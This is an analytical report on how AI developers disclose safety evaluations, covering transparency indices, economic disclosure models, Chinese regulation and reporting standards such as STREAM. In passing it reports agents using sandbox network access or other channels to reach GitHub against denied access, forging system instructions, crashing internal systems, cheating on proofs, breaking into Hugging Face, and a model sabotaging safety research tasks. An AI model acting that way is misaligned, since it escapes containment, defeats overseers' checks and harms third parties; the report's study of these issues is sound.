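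A company's Stanford score also depends on its own effort, and those that filled in a transparency report for the researchers scored considerably higher than those that left the researchers to search. Wan and colleagues had to gather the information themselves for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the researchers had also replaced many of the questions, so not all of the fall reflects greater secrecy.

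xAI is the clearest example of how much a ranking depends on its method. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated its documentation at about 80% complete, level with Anthropic's. The study used three language models to label each topic in a set of search results as "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and took the majority label. This cost less than $3 for 50 models. Safety evaluations and critical risks, which xAI's model cards do address, made up 45% of the marks. But an automatic check for whether a topic appears can't replace a judgement of what the developer wrote about it. Stanford gave xAI 14 out of 100, and a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment of Grok 4.1.

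Neither the Future of Life Institute nor Wan and colleagues scored a developer from Korea, Japan or the Gulf, so their comparisons reveal little about countries other than the United States and China. Naver, a large Korean internet company, published a technical report on its HyperCLOVA X models in April 2024 that includes test results for toxicity and social bias. These content-safety results are useful to a business that wants a chatbot for Korean customers, but a reader worried about weapons or loss of control would find little in the report. One older report can't represent a whole region, but it does show that companies outside the United States and China also publish safety results.

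### Agents

Researchers led by the University of Cambridge examined 30 agents for the 2025 AI Agent Index, using public information up to the end of that year and correspondence with developers. They included only products whose developers were worth more than a billion dollars. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives the main results:

- 25 of the 30 agents came without internal safety results
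- 23 came without data from outside testing
- four had a system card of their own

Thirteen of the agents worked at what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy, but developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them. Developers often evaluate the language model and then add tools, memory and permission to act, any of which can create dangers that testing the model alone would miss. Agents that control a browser lacked the most safety information, with 64% missing, compared with 43% for chat agents.

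The four agents with system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all products of American companies. None of the five Chinese agents had a system card, and only one of the five had published any safety framework or compliance standard. The figures for agents are much better evidence of a general failure to disclose than of a specifically Chinese one. Of the 25 other agents, 21 also lacked a system card, and if the four cards had been assigned at random among the 30 agents, all five Chinese agents would have had none about 46% of the time.

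### Explanations other than nationality

A company's size seems to explain little about whether it publishes safety results. Alibaba is a very large company, but the June table has no dangerous-capability results for its flagship, and the much smaller AI21 Labs scored far higher in Stanford's index. Every developer in the Agent Index was worth over a billion dollars, yet most published no safety results for their agents. Size may still determine which tests a company can run, because testing for biological or cyber risks takes specialists and money, which a small developer might find hard to afford.

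A company's customers may influence its disclosures more than its home country does. The three leaders in Stanford's index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers and security staff can press for information before signing a contract. A person who downloads a free chatbot has no such leverage. But Amazon, also classed as focused on businesses, finished in the middle group, and the index covers much more than safety.

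Companies that release open weights vary widely in how much they disclose. In Stanford's results, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 with open flagships, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 with theirs. These results don't support the idea that openness makes companies secretive, though it could plausibly discourage safety reports. The developer may feel that anyone who wants to know about the model can test it, and it has no monitoring or filters of its own to describe. Because most of the well-known Chinese developers release open weights, any such effect might look like a national habit.

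Distance from the frontier is a better explanation, at least for dangerous-capability evaluations. If a model is clearly weaker than those already available, releasing it adds less danger, and its developer has less reason to commission expensive tests. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the Future of Life Institute chose companies for its index in April 2026, and the institute kept it in as an exception. The three companies with the best risk-assessment grades are the three that have most consistently led the field. Z.ai also fits the explanation. It published little about the dangers of GLM-5 but considerably more about those of GLM-5.3, which it compared with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence.

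Distance from the frontier is a limited explanation for these differences. A less capable open-weight model can still be the most capable one that a criminal can run without filters, so being behind the leaders is not a good reason to skip the tests. It also does not explain why a company would withhold content-safety results, which are cheap to produce. Its effect is also very hard to separate from the effect of nationality, because the comparison covers only nine companies and the strongest are all American or American-owned.

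Differences in law probably explain part of the gap too. The Future of Life Institute lists legislation in California, New York and Illinois requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. It found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses such risks. Chinese companies file their required assessments privately with regulators, so they can comply with the law without publishing anything. But legal duties can't fully explain the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing long system cards before any of these state laws took effect. Mistral, which is based in the European Union, has published none of the relevant results despite the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

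Changes within single companies are perhaps the best argument against treating nationality as decisive. Meta published a thin model card for Llama 4 in April 2025 and, about a year later, a detailed safety report for Muse Spark that involved several outside testers. xAI published one model card six weeks late and a later one on release day. Both companies were American throughout. Meta's improvement followed both California's law taking effect and a change in the company's AI leadership, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. A developer's reporting can change greatly within a year, and a ranking of countries based on a handful of companies could change just as fast.

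## What silence tells us about testing

When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, the model's system card mentioned no safety evaluations. In *The problem with DeepSeek*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, Shakeel Hashim concluded that the company did not appear to have run any before release. He conceded that DeepSeek might have tested the model without publishing the results, and that outsiders could not know. Later in the article, he still referred to the company's "apparent negligence".

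Hashim makes the common inference that a developer who publishes no report either ran no test or got a bad result. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the 1980s, mostly about companies that withhold financial news. Their models help show when such inferences hold.

### The inference, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument has four steps.

1. The company has published no safety result for the model.
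2. If the company had tested the model, it would have a result and would know whether it was good.
3. A company with a good result would publish it.
4. So the company either ran no test or got a bad result.

Anyone can check the first premise by searching. The second is usually true, although some tests end without a clear answer. The argument depends mostly on the third, which assumes that publishing takes little money or effort, that readers will believe the result, and that a good result will earn the company something, such as customers, investors or goodwill.

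The conclusion also leaves open whether the company never tested its model or withheld a bad result. A company that never tested doesn't know what it has released, whereas a company with a bad result released the model knowing the danger. "Negligence" describes the first case better. The remedies differ too, because a rule that forces companies to publish existing results doesn't require them to run tests.

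### Why good results should come out

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently made the case for the third premise in 1981. Their reasoning is known as the unravelling argument. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's notes for a Stanford course, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Each student can show an employer the true figure or say nothing.

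Suppose only students with at least 3.8 show their grades. The rest average 2.9, and the employer treats each of them as a 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better by showing their grade. Once they do, the average of those still silent drops to 2.45, so the students above 2.45 show their grades too. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has no reason to show their grade.

If we replace the students with AI developers and the grades with safety results, silence means that a developer has the worst model on the market. Readers can treat any silent developer as if it had scored zero. This supports the popular inference that silence means a bad result, but not that it means no test was run, because the argument assumes that every developer has a result and that every reader knows this.

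The prediction is too strong for real companies. Google said in April 2025 that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an adviser to xAI said the same about Grok 4, but both companies took weeks to publish. Smith calls the unravelling result "non-descriptive" and then presents two models that explain why silence can last.

### When readers can't tell whether a test took place

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back news, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. His explanation was that some managers have no news and can't prove it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes what follows from this in a market with buyers and sellers. Buyers can't assume the worst about a silent seller, who may have nothing to disclose, so sellers with sufficiently bad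 news can stay silent and be mistaken for sellers who have no information.

An AI developer is in a similar position, because it is very hard to prove that it has not run a test. To show how much hiding this allows, consider a small example in which safety results are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (safest). A share *p* of firms have tested their models, and the rest have nothing to publish. Firms that have tested publish results above a cut-off *t* and withhold lower ones.

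The silent group then consists of two kinds of firm. The untested ones make up 1 − *p* of all firms, and their models would average 0.5. The ones hiding a result make up *pt* of all firms and average *t*/2. Readers can't tell them apart, so they value every silent firm at the average of the whole group:

((1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2) / (1 − *p* + *pt*)

A firm whose result is exactly *t* should gain nothing by switching between publishing and silence, so this average has to equal *t*. Multiplying out gives

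(*p*/2)*t*² + (1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*)/2 = 0

and the solution between 0 and 1 is *t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

If 500 of 1,000 firms have tested, the cut-off is about 0.41, so 207 of the tested firms hide their results and 293 publish. The 500 untested firms are also silent, so 707 firms are silent in total, and 29% of them are hiding a result. If 900 firms have tested, the cut-off falls to 0.24 and only 316 firms are silent, but 216 of them, or 68%, are hiding a result.

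| Share of firms that have tested | Cut-off for publishing | Share of firms that stay silent | Share of silent firms that have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Where testing is rare, a firm that publishes no safety evaluation has most likely not tested. As testing becomes more common, there is more reason to suspect that a silent firm has tested and withheld the results.

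In this model, as people commonly assume, a silent firm has either run no test or got a below-average result. Smith proves that the cut-off always lies below the overall average, so a firm with an above-average result always publishes it. The table gives the odds of each explanation for silence.

The model is of little use for explaining differences between countries, however. Smith also shows that when results follow a bell curve, the share of firms that publish does not depend on the average result, as long as readers know that average. If everyone knew that one country's AI models were less safe than another's, readers would expect worse results from a firm there that did not publish, and firms in both countries would publish equally often. A low publishing rate is therefore poor evidence that a country's AI models are less safe.

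Some of the assumptions are doubtful for AI. The example assumes that chance determines whether a model is tested, so untested models are on average as safe as tested ones. A real developer that suspects a bad result may choose not to test, in which case silence is a stronger sign of an unsafe model than the table indicates. The example also requires testing to be expensive or difficult. Otherwise every firm would test, because it could publish a good result and hide a bad one.

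### When publishing has a price

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia, another accounting theorist, published a model in which every firm has a result but disclosing it is costly. The cost can come from producing and verifying the information, or from the damage done when competitors read it. A firm publishes its result only if the good impression it would make is worth more than the cost.

Suppose results are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, publishing has a cost *c* in the same units, and firms below a new cut-off *T* stay silent. Silent firms then average *T*/2. A firm at the cut-off does equally well by publishing, which gives it *T* − *c*, or by staying silent, which gives it *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. At a cost of 0.1, the worst fifth of firms stay silent. At 0.3, the worst three-fifths do, including some with above-average results. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no firm gains by publishing, even with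 a perfect score.

The popular inference that a silent developer is hiding a bad result can fail in the model where publishing is expensive, because a firm may have tested, got a good result and still have no reason to publish it. In the other model, where the only obstacle is that readers don't know whether a test took place, suspicion is justified.

The quality of a test also affects disclosure. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites Verrecchia's later finding that firms disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding it then does them more harm. By the same reasoning, a developer with a clear virology score would find it harder to stay silent than one with an ambiguous result from a new test of deception.

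Smith's notes also allow for two countries settling into different practices even if their developers face identical costs. With some distributions of results, though not the even one used here, the same costs can support two stable patterns, one with more silence than the other. Every firm does at least as well under the more secretive pattern, because readers think better of silent firms when good ones are among them. Nobody has tested whether this describes the United States and China.

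### When almost everyone is silent

The share of releases with published safety results does not alone show how many releases developers tested. SemiAnalysis found published results for 3.6% of 857 Chinese releases, and both Dye's model and Verrecchia's can reproduce that figure. In Dye's model, developers would have tested only about 7% of the releases and withheld roughly half of the results. In Verrecchia's model, they would have tested all of the releases and faced a publication cost of about 0.48.

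Silence is weak evidence about quality in either case, because nearly every release is silent. The silent releases would average 0.49 in the first model and 0.48 in the second, against 0.5 for all releases. This result doesn't depend on the models. Even if all 31 disclosed releases had perfect scores, the other 826 would still average 0.48.

A reader needs other evidence to judge whether the average Chinese release is safe, since 0.5 is only the middle of an invented scale. Silence is much more informative among companies that normally publish. In the table's last row, where 99% of firms have tested, the few silent ones average only 0.09. If Anthropic or OpenAI released its next flagship model without a report, that would be a stronger warning than another undocumented variant from Alibaba.

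### What readers reward

The most important assumption in both models is that readers reward safety. Each firm wants readers to think its AI system is as safe as possible, and a better test result always improves its position.

Chinese companies may have reason to withhold even good test results. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, an article by Chang and Hsiao in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, cites Sarah Sun, who heads the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore non-profit. According to Sun, American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly to support their fundraising, while Chinese companies avoid drawing attention to risks because regulators and investors are reluctant to accept a model that looks risky. If merely mentioning bioweapons frightens investors, publishing even a reassuring result may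 harm a company more than silence. This is one expert's explanation, but it would account for a lot of silence without any bad results.

Companies that publish poor safety results may also draw criticism for them. DeepSeek published an unflattering jailbreak figure for R1, and the China Media Project then used it in Lingua Sinica to argue that China lags on AI safety. If DeepSeek had not published the figure, its critics would have had less to quote.

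For dangerous capabilities, it isn't clear which results are good, because a high cyber score can both alarm safety-minded readers and attract customers. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming security flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. It also reported that GLM-5.3 scored lower than Mythos 5, 54.4% against 78.0%, on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Baptista and Chen, who reported the figures for Reuters, note that nobody has independently verified them.

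If developers publish cyber scores mainly to attract customers, the silent companies would be those whose models are bad at hacking and so less dangerous, which is the opposite of what silence is usually taken to mean. A developer that has to please both customers and people concerned about safety can't tell how either group will react to a score, so publishing nothing may be the safest choice, as the title of CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) suggests.

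### What Chinese developers test without publishing

How often Chinese developers test probably depends on the kind of test. Chinese regulators require private filings, so at least some content-safety testing must happen out of public view. According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index found that other binding rules, on incident reporting and content labelling, gave Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators. Still, none of the three Chinese firms had a public safety framework.

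The Indian Express reports that, according to SemiAnalysis, China's latest governance framework imposes no mandatory duties linked to what a model can do, and the binding rules mainly concern applications and their effects on users. A CAICT report, summarised in the newsletter AI Safety in China, finds that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

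Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, concludes that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. A company with that attitude would run the tests that regulators require and have little reason to run others. If a developer reports nothing about biological risks or loss of control, it is therefore plausible that it ran no tests for them, or at least more plausible than it would be for forbidden content.

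There are some signs that developers test their models without publishing the results. DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, including a promise to identify severe threats through red-teaming, meaning deliberate attacks by testers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The commitments don't show that any testing took place, but in September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had quietly completed an internal evaluation of frontier risks. The report, which Chang and Hsiao summarise, relied on unnamed sources, gave no details of the evaluation's scope or timing, and contained no comment from DeepSeek.

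If the sources were right, DeepSeek ran at least one serious evaluation and published nothing about it, which is direct evidence against inferring from a missing report that no test was done. Their account doesn't show that DeepSeek tested V3.2, which came out about three months after the newspaper's story. It also doesn't show how the evaluation turned out, so a bad result could still be the reason DeepSeek didn't publish.

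The companies' own technical papers are better evidence, because the companies put their names to them. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, went through papers that Chinese developers published in 2026, looking for admissions about agents that misbehave. He found quite a few:

- Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during early testing, because more capable agents explore more aggressively.
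- Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all reported agents that used the network access available in their sandboxes to look for answers outside the test, including on the code-sharing site GitHub.
- DeepSeek added that its model reached GitHub through other channels after the company had denied it access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems.
- Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, and found GLM-5.3 the most inclined to try to leave the sandbox for answers. Alibaba did not measure whether the attempts worked.

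None of the papers describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or caused an incident in somebody else's systems.

These are mostly observations from training and development, and few would count as planned safety evaluations before release. But they show that several Chinese developers watch for dangerous behaviour and sometimes publish unflattering findings. The simple models can't explain this, because firms in those models never volunteer bad news. Smith mentions the same problem in finance, where managers often disclose bad news, perhaps to gain a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. AI developers may have a further reason, which is that other engineers read their technical papers and are more likely to respect an honest account of a crashed training system than to hold it against the company.

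The gaps in the papers are informative too. MiniMax, which Colville considers the most opaque of the group, wrote openly about models that cheat in mathematical proofs but said nothing about attempts to leave a sandbox. Moonshot described its trouble controlling Kimi K3 but did not mention the model looking for answers outside its sandbox. In August, the American start-up Frontier Security ran K3 in a misconfigured sandbox that allowed access to certain websites, and the model went straight to GitHub. Moonshot's silence did not mean that the behaviour was absent, but it is unclear whether the company had seen it.

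### Z.ai's vulnerability ledger

The Chinese company Z.ai published a good deal and then withdrew it. In August 2026 it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, by two weeks according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At the same time, it opened a public ledger of the flaws the model had found in other people's software.

The ledger listed 2,436 findings on August 18, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai had disclosed 53 and kept the other 2,383 under embargo, and it classed 1,097 as critical or high severity. Embargoes are normal in security work because they give software owners time to fix a flaw before attackers learn about it.

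The entries were useful evidence of what GLM-5.3 could do, because outsiders could check each disclosed flaw against the real program. A benchmark score, by contrast, depends on somebody's choice of test problems. The entries were not a safety evaluation in the usual sense, since they described weaknesses in software and not in the model.

Z.ai later removed the ledger from its website. Colville reports that the company now promises there to publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. China regulates how companies and researchers disclose such flaws. Z.ai had maintained that it listed only vulnerabilities that were already public. Colville concludes that even when Chinese developers want to disclose information, the government controls the channels they use.

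His explanation is likely, but no public order confirms it, and Z.ai may have acted on its own to stay out of trouble. Either way, the removal seems to have had little to do with a bad result. A reader who visited the site afterwards would have been wrong to conclude that Z.ai had nothing to show, and probably wrong to conclude that it had something to hide.

Under rules from 2025, Chinese companies have to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Colville notes that the United States has no comprehensive requirement to inform the public either. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. In China, both the developer and the victim may report only to the state, so public silence is weaker evidence there that no incident occurred.

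### Reasons to withhold, and what a company could still publish

Some reasons for keeping results private are good, but each justifies withholding only certain details. A company with such a reason can usually still publish other information.

Published safety results can help people misuse a model. Suppose testers find that a model gives real help with three of the seven steps towards a biological weapon. If the developer named those steps, an attacker would learn when to rely on the model and when to look for help elsewhere. Publishing the exact prompts would be more dangerous, because anyone could copy them. The danger is greatest for open-weight models, because the developer can't block a prompt after publishing it by mistake.

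The usual answer is to publish the verdict and restrict the details. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which describes a test of how well models resist jailbreaks, recommends publishing aggregate results and giving affected organisations and authorised reviewers controlled access to the detailed evidence. Heron's developer could give attackers little help while publishing the version tested, the risk area, the dates, the testers' names and whether the model crossed the company's threshold.

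A critic could object that publishing even the bare verdict that a model can assist with a weapon would attract people who want to misuse it. For a hosted model, the developer can strengthen its filters before publishing. The objection is correct for an open-weight model, but if even a one-line verdict is too dangerous to publish, then the developer shouldn't release the weights either.

Secrecy can also protect the test, because published questions may end up in the training data of later models, and a high score may then reflect memorization. The MLCommons paper notes that the more prompts and methods are public, the harder it is to establish that a developer did not train its model on them. This is a strong reason to withhold questions, but not results. A developer can report a score, describe the kinds of question and how it graded the answers, and print a few retired examples. It could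 also keep a second, private set of questions and report whether the scores on the two sets differ.

Commercial secrecy is the reason for not publishing that is closest to Verrecchia's model. Safety tests can reveal which capabilities a company is working on, how its filters work and where a competitor might overtake it. Companies guard such information even when the law requires them to publish it. Smith cites research showing that firms frequently redact the contracts they file with the American securities regulator.

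However, whether disclosure helps rivals depends on what they would do with the information. In Smith's account, a firm prefers to keep quiet about a growing market because the news draws competitors in, but it is glad to share news of its own technical progress, which tends to discourage them. AI developers do the same when they fill their launch announcements with coding and mathematics scores, which reveal at least as much about a model's strength as a refusal rate does. They could likewise publish safety scores without revealing the training recipe or the design of the filters.

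The last reason is the hardest to address, because the company may not be free to choose what it publishes. A Chinese developer that publishes a security finding through the wrong channel may break the law, and one that announces a serious risk may attract harmful attention from officials. Urging a developer to be more transparent does little if the regulator decides what it may publish.

Some official channels allow publication. According to ChinAI, CAICT invites companies to register their models for safety assessments, then issues certificates and publicises the results. A regulator might accept a certificate that named the model, the test and the grade but left out the details, although CAICT has so far anonymised most of its results for Chinese models. If the authorities forbid even that, readers have no grounds for blaming the company for its silence, but they still don't know whether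 the model is safe.

A company that can't publish any findings could still disclose that a test took place. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, examines what happens when investors may find out whether a firm has received information, even if they don't learn its content. The more likely they are to find out, the fewer results the firm withholds. In the example above, a firm that everyone knows has tested can no longer pass as untested, so unravelling starts again.

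A company that already has a bad result won't want to announce that the test exists, so it has to commit to disclosing the test in advance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses reviews by outside evaluators who work inside a developer, describes one option, in which the two sides agree beforehand that the developer may block publication of the findings but that the purpose and dates of the review become public regardless. Developers might accept these terms more readily than full publication, though full publication would also let the public see the scope and quality of the review. If the developer blocked the findings, readers would still know that a review had taken place and that the developer had chosen to withhold the results.

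## How much a published safety report lets a reader check

Readers may learn little from a published safety report. Meta's model card for Llama 4, for example, described weapons-related tests without giving the results. To judge a result, readers need to know what danger the test is meant to measure, which version of the model was tested and under what conditions, what score would have been worrying, and what the company did in response to the result.

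### One biology score, with and without context

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its sample passages describe an imaginary model, Apex 2.7, whose developer reports an average of 47.3% on a biology test. A reader couldn't tell from that score alone whether Apex is dangerous.

If the developer adds that 15 experts with doctorates averaged 62% on the same test, Apex looks weaker than an expert. The gap is probably real, because the 95% confidence intervals barely overlap (42.1–52.5% for Apex and 51.7–72.3% for the experts).

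A threshold shows how the developer interprets the score. In another sample passage, the developer and an outside body agreed before the test that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. The model, Apex, scored 47.3%, which by that rule is strong evidence that it lacks this skill. The threshold has to be agreed before the test because a developer who already knew the score could pick a threshold just above it.

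McCaslin and colleagues wrote each passage to illustrate a different point, so the figures don't fit together perfectly. If undergraduates score 60% on a test and specialists score 62%, the test hardly measures expertise. A reader who had only the threshold could not see this, which is a good reason to publish both figures.

The imaginary developer also reports that Apex reached 52.6% with extra scaffolding, meaning software that organises the model's work on a task. It reached 63.7% when it also had more computing time and got credit for the best of five answers.

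| What the developer has published | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| Apex scored 47.3% | Nothing about danger |
| Experts averaged 62% | Apex is probably weaker than a specialist |
| A score below 60% rules the capability out, by prior agreement | Apex lacks the capability |
| With more effort from the testers, Apex scored 63.7% | The test no longer rules the capability out |

An attacker who can't tell which of five answers is best would get less help than the 63.7% figure suggests. The 47.3% figure, however, came from the finished version with its safeguards on, so refusals may have lowered it.

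### The STREAM standard, item by item

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. The three lead authors each drafted a checklist, merged the drafts and then revised the result using comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A reviewer gives full, half or no credit for each criterion. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, such as those for human grading and automatic grading.

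| Group | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The capability and the threat that the test stands for; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability; a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and who checked it. For human graders: who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. For an automatic grader: which model it was, its instructions, and whether anyone compared its grades with other graders' |
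| Elicitation (3) | The exact model version; the safeguards in force and any attempts to get round them; the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Performance (3) | The average or best score; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline (5) | For a human comparison: who took part, how they scored, and what time and resources they had. Otherwise: why there is no human comparison, and what else readers can compare the score with |
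| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion about risk and its effect on the company's decisions; what evidence would have changed it; how performance may improve in the coming months; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any notable disagreements |

In the sample threat description, a few people with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree try to make a dangerous pathogen. Readers can use this description to judge whether the test measures the kind of help such people would need. A sample question makes that much easier because it shows whether the model had to recall a textbook fact or plan a procedure. The developer may black out the pathogen's name and the sensitive steps.

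Without the model version, nobody can match a safety score to a product. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names of model families. API customers get dated snapshots, such as the one from August 7, 2025. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the card does not identify the snapshot OpenAI tested, so an auditor can't tell which one produced the published scores.

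McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both with and without safeguards. Testing with them shows how the product behaves, and testing without them shows what people could get out of it if they defeated the safeguards. A developer can't assume that the score without safeguards will be higher. OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also damages other abilities. Safeguards can also distort a capability score by passing tasks to another model. When the ranking firm Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 took over on roughly 8% of tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, so the score partly measures Opus.

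Comparisons with human performance can mislead too. If the participants are short of time or don't try very hard, they score badly and the model looks more dangerous than it is. Some developers compare a new model only with their previous one, which can make it look less dangerous than it is, because small increases add up over successive models.

The criteria on interpretation cover how the score relates to the release decision. In the sample text, the developer rates Apex as a medium risk, adds monitoring and filters, and decides not to delay the release. Its evaluation team had two weeks to discuss the results. According to McCaslin and colleagues, staff had only a few hours or days for some real models.

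A developer can leave out sensitive details and still get credit for them if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, that vouches for them in the report. But everything else has to be in one document. For example, if a test's creators published human scores in their own paper, the developer gets no credit for a human baseline unless it repeats those scores.

STREAM rates only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a badly designed test or a model that nobody should release. The first version covers only question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks in chemistry and biology, though most of the criteria would suit cyber tests equally well.

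### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues checked three model reports against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4, and the June version of Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently graded most of the tests, and all three authors settled disagreements together. The companies could object before publication.

Of 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly for at least one test in at least one report, and eight were met fully. No report met nearly that many for a single test. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only eight of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most five of 19.

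Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google gave confidence intervals for its result but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how close the model had come to an expert. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison somewhat favors Gemini, because the humans had taken a harder version of the test.

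None of the reports met the other seven criteria. The paper found no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no statement of which results would have overturned the company's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, tested Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers can't tell whether the model had to look up facts or work out a plan. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how many the model would have to cross to change the overall conclusion.

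All three authors also helped write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own standard. The companies could hardly have followed it, because it was published after their reports. Reed and colleagues also chose three of the most detailed reports available, so the typical report of that period was probably worse. They think reporting has become more detailed over time, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites analyses that found a decline. It adds that developers often mention outside evaluators in system cards but say little about what those evaluators did.

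### The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A year later, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was so long that even a practised reader skipped parts of it. The reader, who reviewed the card on LessWrong in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, counted 319 pages.

The Norwegian research institute Simula compared this card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, without testing the models. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because they depend on internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to customers. OpenAI and Google have similar practices. Anthropic published more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about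 contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. However, it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

The more serious criticism concerns how Anthropic reported results that got worse. The UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to study its own behaviour. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic disclosed all this in the card, but with little emphasis and under a reassuring headline. Simula calls this the clearest case of presenting the model as better than the evidence shows. Simula also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

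Simula's criticism of the headline seems fair, but it was possible only because Anthropic had printed the British result and kept publishing cards. A series of mediocre reports can be more useful than a single excellent one, because readers need earlier results to see that a model has got worse.

Simula also objected to a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling users. The safeguard was apparently meant to stop people from using the model to develop other frontier language models. Users could have learned about it from the card Anthropic published on June 9, 2026, if they read far enough. Anthropic revised the card two days later. In the revised version, reproduced in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the safeguard passes the request to an Opus model, much as Fable's other filters do.

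### Evaluation Cards

STREAM relies on developers to write better reports. In *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026), Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues doubt that many developers will fill in another form, so they use software to collect what is already public. Their working website combines descriptions of tests, records of test runs and details of models. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Michael Riegler, who led Simula's analysis, is a co-author.

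The website attaches four signals to the results:

- **Reproducibility:** whether the published settings would let someone run the test again.
- **Completeness:** how much of the expected documentation exists for the benchmark.
- **Provenance:** whether the developer or an outsider reported the score.
- **Comparability:** whether scores differ by more than 5% between test set-ups or between organisations.

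The EvalEval Coalition's project gives no grades or rankings. Policymakers can read its signals as plain sentences, and researchers can see which settings are missing. Anyone can report a wrong number with a source, and the coalition keeps a record of the corrections.

Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lack at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For most tests they looked for only two settings, the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and the maximum answer length. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. In those cases, the outsiders had given 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers 0.0%.

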